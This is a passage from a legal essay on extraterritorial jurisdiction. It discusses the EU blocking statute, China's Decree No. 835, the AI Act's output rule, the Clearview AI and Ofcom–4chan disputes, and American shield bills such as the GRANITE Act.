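The reply is that judges already do something similar. Clopton (2016) observes in *Judging Foreign States* that American courts routinely assess foreign judgments, laws, legal systems and interests, and sometimes find that they fall short of American standards. That shows judges can understand foreign law well enough to evaluate it. But checking whether a foreign court gave someone a fair trial is easier than deciding whether British insurance policy matters more than American competition policy, because judges have no common scale for comparing the two policies.

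Comity does not require courts to balance countries' interests. Dodge notes that many comity doctrines are fairly firm rules, such as the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad. Breyer and Kennett likewise asked whose customers or users the law would protect or control, rather than ranking one country's policies against another's. A rule can still favour one group of countries, as Michaels's criticism of *Empagran* shows, but governments and companies can at least predict its effects. Some scholars would leave these decisions to the government rather than the courts. Dodge objects that this would compromise judicial independence and force ministers to make individual decisions that may offend foreign governments.

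### The EU's blocking statute

*Hartford Fire* gives governments a reason to forbid their companies to obey American law, rather than merely permit what it bans. An American court that follows the case will see no conflict between an American ban on trade with Iran and a foreign law that allows the trade, but companies cannot obey both laws if the foreign one forbids them to comply with the ban. Britain provided an early model in the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid compliance with foreign measures that damage British trading interests and lets British businesses recover part of certain foreign damages awards.

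The EU adopted its own blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996. *Updated Blocking Statute in support of Iran nuclear deal* (EUbusiness, 2018) reproduces the European Commission's explanation of how it works. Suppose a Danish company sells pumps to a factory in Iran, and the United States threatens to sanction the company unless it stops.

1. The regulation applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. In 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, the Commission added them to the list.
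2. The Danish company may not comply with a listed law. If the sanctions affect its finances, it should inform the Commission within thirty days. Each member state sets and enforces its own penalties.
3. The company can ask the Commission for permission to comply, but only if defying the sanctions would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's.
4. If an American court rules against the company under a listed law, the ruling has no effect in the EU.
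5. The company can sue whoever caused it loss by applying the sanctions. A court in a member state can order the seizure and sale of that person's assets to pay for the damage.

None of this stops American authorities from acting against the company's property in the United States. A business that depends on American customers or banks may therefore prefer a European fine to American sanctions.

The Court of Justice addressed this problem in *Bank Melli Iran* (2021). Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch soon after the sanctions returned. The Court held that the ban on compliance applied even without an order from an American authority. A company could end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggested at first sight that it was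 complying with the sanctions, it had to prove another motive. If it could not, a national court could annul the termination unless this would cause the company disproportionate losses. In judging proportionality, the court should also consider whether the company had applied for permission to comply.

The General Court ruled on permission to comply with American sanctions in *Middle East Bank* (December 2025), summarised in Cassidy Levy Kent's *General Court of the EU Issues Blocking Statute Decision* (2025). Clearstream, which holds securities for investors in Germany, had frozen an Iranian bank's bonds because of the sanctions. The bank sued in Frankfurt, and Clearstream asked the Commission for permission to comply. The Commission granted it in April 2023, backdated to Clearstream's application in February 2021. The bank challenged this decision and a later extension, and lost on every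 point. The judges accepted the backdating and held that the procedure gave the bank no right to see the full decisions or have its interests considered. The Commission had wrongly described the bank as state-owned, but the error did not matter because the bank was on the American sanctions list either way.

An Iranian customer can therefore rely on the ban against a European company, as Bank Melli did, until the Commission lifts it, possibly retroactively. The statute exists to protect the EU and European businesses, whose foreign customers benefit only incidentally.

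### China's Decree No. 835

China's central government, the State Council, issued a much broader instrument in 2026. Decree No. 835, dated 7 April and published on 13 April, lets the Ministry of Justice and other departments decide whether a foreign measure amounts to improper extraterritorial jurisdiction, without tying them to a list of foreign laws. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the foreign state, whether the measure harms China's interests, and any other relevant factors. The last item leaves them a great deal of discretion.

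Once the ministry announces such a finding, nobody may implement the measure or help implement it without permission. Chinese citizens and organisations can sue anyone who harms them by implementing it. The ministry can also issue a prohibition order to a particular person or company, and violating the order can lead to fines and restrictions on trade, data transfers and travel. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office explain in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) that companies risk private lawsuits as soon as the ministry announces its finding, but risk these administrative penalties only if they violate an order. The government can also put foreign organisations and individuals that promote a measure on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and bar them from doing business there.

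The ministry first used the decree against the EU. In May 2026 it objected to the European Commission's investigation of subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In August it objected to a similar investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which was planning to take over the German retailer Ceconomy. The August announcement objected to demands for information about operations inside China but, as the law firm CMS notes in *State Council Decree 835*, did not dispute the EU's power to review the case. This comes close to the distinction between making a rule and enforcing it abroad, though a letter from Brussels asking for documents is very different from European inspectors searching an office in Beijing. CMS knew of no prohibition order under the decree by then.

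Under Article 4, China also claims authority over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. The official summary in Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) presents this power alongside the measures against other states. China therefore accepts extraterritorial jurisdiction in principle and objects to what it regards as excessive forms of it. Other states can make the same complaint about China. Beijing defended its new ethnic unity law against this complaint in June 2026, as China Daily's *China rejects 'long-arm jurisdiction' criticism of new ethnic unity law* (2026) reports.

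China's best-known blocking measure of 2026 came on 2 May, when the Ministry of Commerce forbade Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of dealing in Iranian oil. The ministry relied on blocking rules from 2021, which cover foreign interference in trade between China and third countries. Decree No. 835 leaves such cases to those rules in the first instance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026) reports that American agencies nevertheless warned companies on 30 November that the decree itself could penalise them for obeying foreign sanctions and export controls. The ministry rejected the warning the next day.

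### What blocking proves

When states block foreign laws, their resistance can help create or confirm a customary rule only if they act because they believe the laws are illegal, not simply because they dislike them. Some governments have expressly claimed illegality. The preamble to Regulation 2271/96 states that the listed laws "violate international law", and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the same of the American sanctions in May 2026.

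Blocking itself proves much less than these statements do. As Dodge explains, custom does not require states to apply foreign law or recognise foreign judgments. A state can therefore refuse to give effect to even a lawful foreign measure and tell people on its territory not to cooperate. Retaliation is more revealing when it would normally breach a duty to the other state. International law excuses such a breach as a countermeasure only if the other state broke the law first, so a government that relies on this excuse has to claim that the other state acted illegally.

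The EU and China both regulate conduct abroad, so when they call a foreign law's extraterritorial reach illegal, they can hardly mean that all extraterritorial laws are illegal. China tests both its own claims and foreign ones for an appropriate connection, which fits the view that custom requires a genuine connection. The American sanctions on trade with Iran are also a poor test of the effects doctrine, because the United States uses them to put pressure on Iran, and the sale of a Danish pump to an Iranian factory hardly affects American prices. A government can call those sanctions illegal and still accept that the United States may punish a foreign cartel for overcharging Americans.

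The EU can still maintain that the sanctions are illegal even though the Commission let Clearstream comply with them. In granting permission, the Commission had to consider how much harm defiance would cause, which is a separate question from whether the sanctions were lawful.

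## Foreign digital and AI services

The EU calls some American laws illegal because of their reach, but much of its own digital law also applies to companies abroad. In *Where EU digital law stops*, Schrepel (2026) examined 34 EU instruments and found 273 rules that determine whom they cover. Twenty of the instruments apply to firms with no establishment in the Union, though none of the five adopted between 2000 and 2015 does. Of the 273 rules, 72 are exclusions, for example for research and very small businesses. The study counts provisions and does not measure how often authorities act against foreign firms.

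The most common trigger is still an establishment in the Union, which is the trigger for 52 rules. Other rules depend on selling a product, providing a service or having users there. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, is the only one of the 34 laws that can apply because somebody uses a system's output in the Union.

### The AI Act's triggers

The Act mainly regulates providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. Under Article 2(1), it applies to them in three situations:

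1. A provider places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there, wherever the provider is based.
2. A deployer is established or located in the Union.
3. The provider or deployer is in a third country, but "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This is the output rule.

In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, the German legal researcher Bartylla calls the output rule novel and far-reaching, while the other triggers mirror ordinary product-safety law. The rule covers AI systems but not general-purpose models, such as the language models that companies build many products on.

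Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason for the output rule. Without the rule, a bank in Paris could avoid the Act by paying a contractor in India to run loan applications through an AI system and return a score for each. The scores would decide who gets a loan in Paris, but nobody would have supplied the system to anyone in the EU.

The recital is narrower than the article because it covers only output "intended" for use in the Union. The European Parliament had put this condition in the binding text, but negotiators moved it to the preamble. Courts can use a recital to interpret an article but not to contradict it. It is also unclear whose intention counts. Bartylla argues that it must be the deployer's or user's, because providers generally do not care what happens to the output, and that knowledge alone should be enough. The condition would then exclude very little, since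 most people know where they are using a result. If the provider had to intend the use instead, the recital would protect many firms that never sought European business.

### A résumé score used in Paris

An example from Schrepel shows how far the output rule extends. A Californian company sells résumé-scoring software to an employer in Texas. The software runs on American servers, and the employer pays in dollars. The employer then uses the scores to fill a post in its Paris office, which brings the Californian company under the AI Act. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the company would have to manage and document the risks and design the software so that people can oversee it.

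If the Paris office counts as an establishment, it might bring the employer under the Act even without the output rule. The Californian company has no such link, so it is the harder case under international law.

Objective territoriality requires a constituent element to occur in the Union. Hiring someone for a job in Paris happens at least partly in France, but the Californian company designed, tested and documented its software at home. Under the output rule, the company's duties depend on the employer's use of the scores, so the EU can call its jurisdiction territorial, much as a state could by including economic loss in the definition of an offence. But in *Lotus* the French officer's own negligence helped to sink the Turkish ship, whereas here an independent customer decides whether anything happens in France. If a manager in Houston reads the scores and chooses the candidate, even the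 use arguably takes place in Texas.

The qualified effects test requires effects to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. Suppose 400 people apply for the post and the software rejects 380 of them before anyone reads their résumés. The effect on those 380 is immediate and may be serious, but one vacancy has little effect on the French labour market. If a court looked at the company's business as a whole, as the Court of Justice did in *Intel*, the result would depend on its customers. A vendor that supplies hundreds of multinationals can foresee that many will use its scores in Europe, while one whose only customer has no known foreign offices cannot. The wording of the output rule treats both vendors alike and is broader than the qualified effects test, because it does not require effects to be foreseeable or substantial.

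The EU is connected to the Californian company through the employer. The EU can argue that applicants in Paris need the same protection wherever the software runs, and the company can respond that it never chose to deal with Europe. Custom has no settled measure of a genuine connection, and there is little state practice on AI output, so the outcome may depend on which side bears the burden of proof. The United States would struggle to prove a prohibition, as the *Lotus* principle requires, but the EU might also struggle to show that a customer's choice creates a sufficient connection. The EU's case would be much stronger if the company intended, or at least expected, its scores to be used in the EU.

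A conflict with American law in the strict sense of *Hartford Fire* is unlikely. American law does not generally forbid a company to document its software or an employer to supervise it, so both can comply with American law and the Act. The answer is less clear under Justice Kennett's approach in the X Corp case. Who gets a job in Paris is France's concern, but if the company sells everyone the same version, changes it makes for the EU will also affect applicants in Texas.

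French authorities can inspect and fine the Paris office. They cannot do the same in California without American consent, and the software company may own nothing in Europe for them to seize. Their best way to put pressure on the company is through the employer, which may stop buying software that puts its own compliance at risk.

### Bound by a customer's choice

Bartylla objects that the user of the output triggers the rule but the provider bears most of the consequences, so the provider becomes liable for something it did not do. The Californian company, like the motor makers that sold only to a foreign factory, never entered the European market, but unlike them it did not set out to overcharge anyone.

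Defenders can reply that without the rule, firms would escape the Act by running their systems offshore. This reply is persuasive for the Paris bank and its Indian contractor. It also justifies regulating a multinational that scores Paris applicants from its headquarters abroad, since its French competitors have to follow the Act. It is a weaker reason to bind a vendor that knew nothing about the Paris post. But deployers can seldom repair a badly designed system, so a rule that bound only them would leave out the company best able to fix it.

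Bartylla proposes a narrower reading of where someone "uses" an output:

- If a system controls a physical environment, the use takes place there. Software that cools a server farm in Canada is used in Canada, even if European customers depend on the servers.
- If other EU law already regulates the activity and addresses similar risks, the scope of that law decides. Examples are data protection, banking and employment discrimination law.
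- Only in the remaining cases does the location of the affected person decide.

If someone in Paris applies, unprompted, to an American bank that offers no services in Europe, a test based on affected persons would apply the AI Act to the bank's credit-scoring system, because the applicant is in the Union. Bartylla's test would not, because EU banking and data protection rules generally exclude foreign businesses that have not sought European customers. This respects a balance that EU legislators have already struck and makes the rule more predictable. But it would probably not exempt the Californian company, since EU discrimination law covers hiring for a job in Paris.

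For providers in that position, Bartylla relies on proportionality, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires of any limit on the rights it protects. Bartylla argues that a provider should not be liable if it has done everything reasonable to prevent use in the Union, for example by displaying warnings in the system. If the Californian company had forbidden its customers to score applicants for European jobs and the Texan employer had ignored this, the Act would not apply to the company. This is Bartylla's own reading of the Charter, and it tempts providers to formally forbid European use while tolerating it. Still, it addresses the objection directly, because a provider could again choose whether to come under EU law.

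American critics have a broader objection based on sovereignty. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues in *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) that online platforms usually keep one set of terms worldwide, so foreign speech rules shape what Americans can say and see. The same could happen with AI if vendors find it cheaper to maintain one version of a system than two. The EU can reply that this is the vendor's commercial decision, but that assumes the vendor can separate its European business from the rest. Under the output rule, a vendor may be unable to tell which outputs will be used in Europe, in which case the only safe course is to follow EU law everywhere.

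### Clearview AI and its foreign clients

A British case raises a similar question about suppliers and customers. Clearview AI, an American company, collects images of faces from public websites and stores tens of billions of them in a searchable database. A client, typically a police force or security agency, uploads a photograph and receives similar images with related data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The ICO also ordered the company to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it held.

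The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company abroad if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal held that the regulator had no jurisdiction over Clearview, because the company served foreign law enforcement and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025.

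According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring, even without a human watcher, if someone may later use the data to profile a person. The law firm Ashfords explains in *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) that the judges compared this to a security camera, which monitors from the moment it starts recording even if nobody ever views the footage.

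The Upper Tribunal also held that the law covers a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by somebody else. Clearview could therefore come under UK law through its clients' searches, even if it did no monitoring itself. This resembles the output rule, but Clearview has a closer connection to the regulating state than the résumé company does, because it gathered images of people in the UK for its own database before any client ran a search.

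Clearview argued that regulating services to foreign governments would offend comity. The judges rejected this because comity between states does not give immunity to private bodies that serve them (5 Essex Chambers, *The Data Brief*). Foreign governments may still have an interest in the outcome, even if Clearview has no immunity. Clearview says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If that happened, police forces elsewhere would lose a tool that their own law may allow.

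Clearview received permission to appeal on 19 December 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026; no judgment had appeared by early December. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and that its clients' monitoring brings it within the law. It also argues that the law excludes processing for foreign state clients. Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator in the case, argues that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people. Even then, the First-tier Tribunal would have to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified.

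### Where enforcement stops

Winning on jurisdiction does not collect a fine. Without the other state's help, a regulator also needs something at home to act against.

The EU creates such a target by requiring foreign firms to appoint a representative in the Union. Schrepel counts this duty in 12 of the 34 instruments. The GDPR introduced the modern version in 2016, and the other eleven followed from 2021. A representative receives official documents and answers to authorities, and under some instruments is also liable for the foreign firm's breaches. A firm determined to ignore the law can ignore this duty too, so the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets every member state pursue a firm that has no representative. EU rules on financial technology instead forbid financial companies to use a critical foreign provider that refuses to incorporate in the Union.

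Large platforms are easier to reach because most have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *GRANITE ACT*, a Swedish commentary on the American bills, that authorities can enforce decisions against those companies and their assets within the EU. If a firm has neither assets nor staff in the country, the state can still order local internet providers to block its service.

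The British dispute with 4chan, an American message board, tests what a regulator can do when a foreign firm refuses to cooperate. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to services available to UK users, including those based abroad. In 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, but 4chan did not answer. According to *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026), Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography.

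In August 2025 the companies behind 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that the British demands violated their constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. They also objected that Ofcom had sent its orders by email rather than through the two countries' legal assistance treaty, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*. Ofcom replied that it was immune from the suit because it was part of a foreign state.

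Judge Rudolph Contreras agreed with Ofcom and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. American law makes an exception to immunity for commercial activity, but Contreras held that Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He wrote that the forums had tried to "use American courts as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether the British demands violated the American constitution or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States.

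The judge commented on what might happen if Ofcom tried to enforce a fine in the United States. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, quotes the comments in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), though he has an interest in presenting the case as a defeat for Ofcom. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties even when the constitution is not at issue. The judge's comments were not binding, because the case ended on immunity, but they fairly describe how American courts usually treat foreign fines.

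Ofcom has had little more success in other cases. According to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines imposed under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged. Dawes accepted that foreign courts might make some fines impossible to recover.

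Unpaid fines are a poor measure of whether the law works, because the rule was meant to stop British children from being exposed to a site's content, and a site that shuts out British users no longer exposes them to it. Byrne opposes the Act but accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan at home, so the disagreement is over whether an American company must help.

Blocking would be much less useful against the résumé company, which offers no website or service in France that an internet provider could cut off. Its scores affect hiring in Paris through an employer's decision, so French authorities would have to discover that the employer had used them and then act against the employer.

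### American shield bills

American legislators have responded with bills against what they call foreign censorship. Wyoming's House Bill 70, which failed in March 2026, would have let people claim $1 million for each violation or 10 percent of the defendant's American revenue. Two federal bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, followed in August and September. The GRANITE Act was still a proposal on 18 November, when Inserra (2026) argued for it in *The GRANITE Act* on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

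The House version of the GRANITE Act would forbid American courts to recognise or enforce a foreign judgment, fine or order based on a foreign censorship law. The definition covers laws that restrict expression and some that compel disclosure. A fine over résumé scoring would probably fall outside it, though a company might invoke the definition against the AI Act's duties to label AI-generated content. The bill would also remove foreign states' immunity so that an American who received such an order could sue in federal court. The only remedy would be a declaration that the order is unenforceable in the United States, according to the R Street Institute, which supports the bill.

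Any state may refuse to enforce foreign penalties, and Congress did something similar for foreign libel judgments in 2010. The GRANITE Act would be milder than the EU's blocking statute because it would not forbid Americans to comply with the foreign law. A platform with European subsidiaries could still be fined in Europe and would probably keep obeying the foreign law. The bill would mainly help firms like 4chan, which could get a declaration without waiting for Ofcom to bring a case.

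Removing immunity is harder to defend. Under customary law, states generally owe one another immunity for sovereign acts, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 in a case between Germany and Italy. Contreras found that Ofcom's demands were regulation, a typical sovereign act. Immunity ordinarily protects a state from the lawsuit itself, whatever the remedy, so it would ordinarily apply even to a declaration that takes no money from Britain. The bill would also have American courts judge decisions that British officials made in Britain, on the ground that those decisions affect Americans at home.
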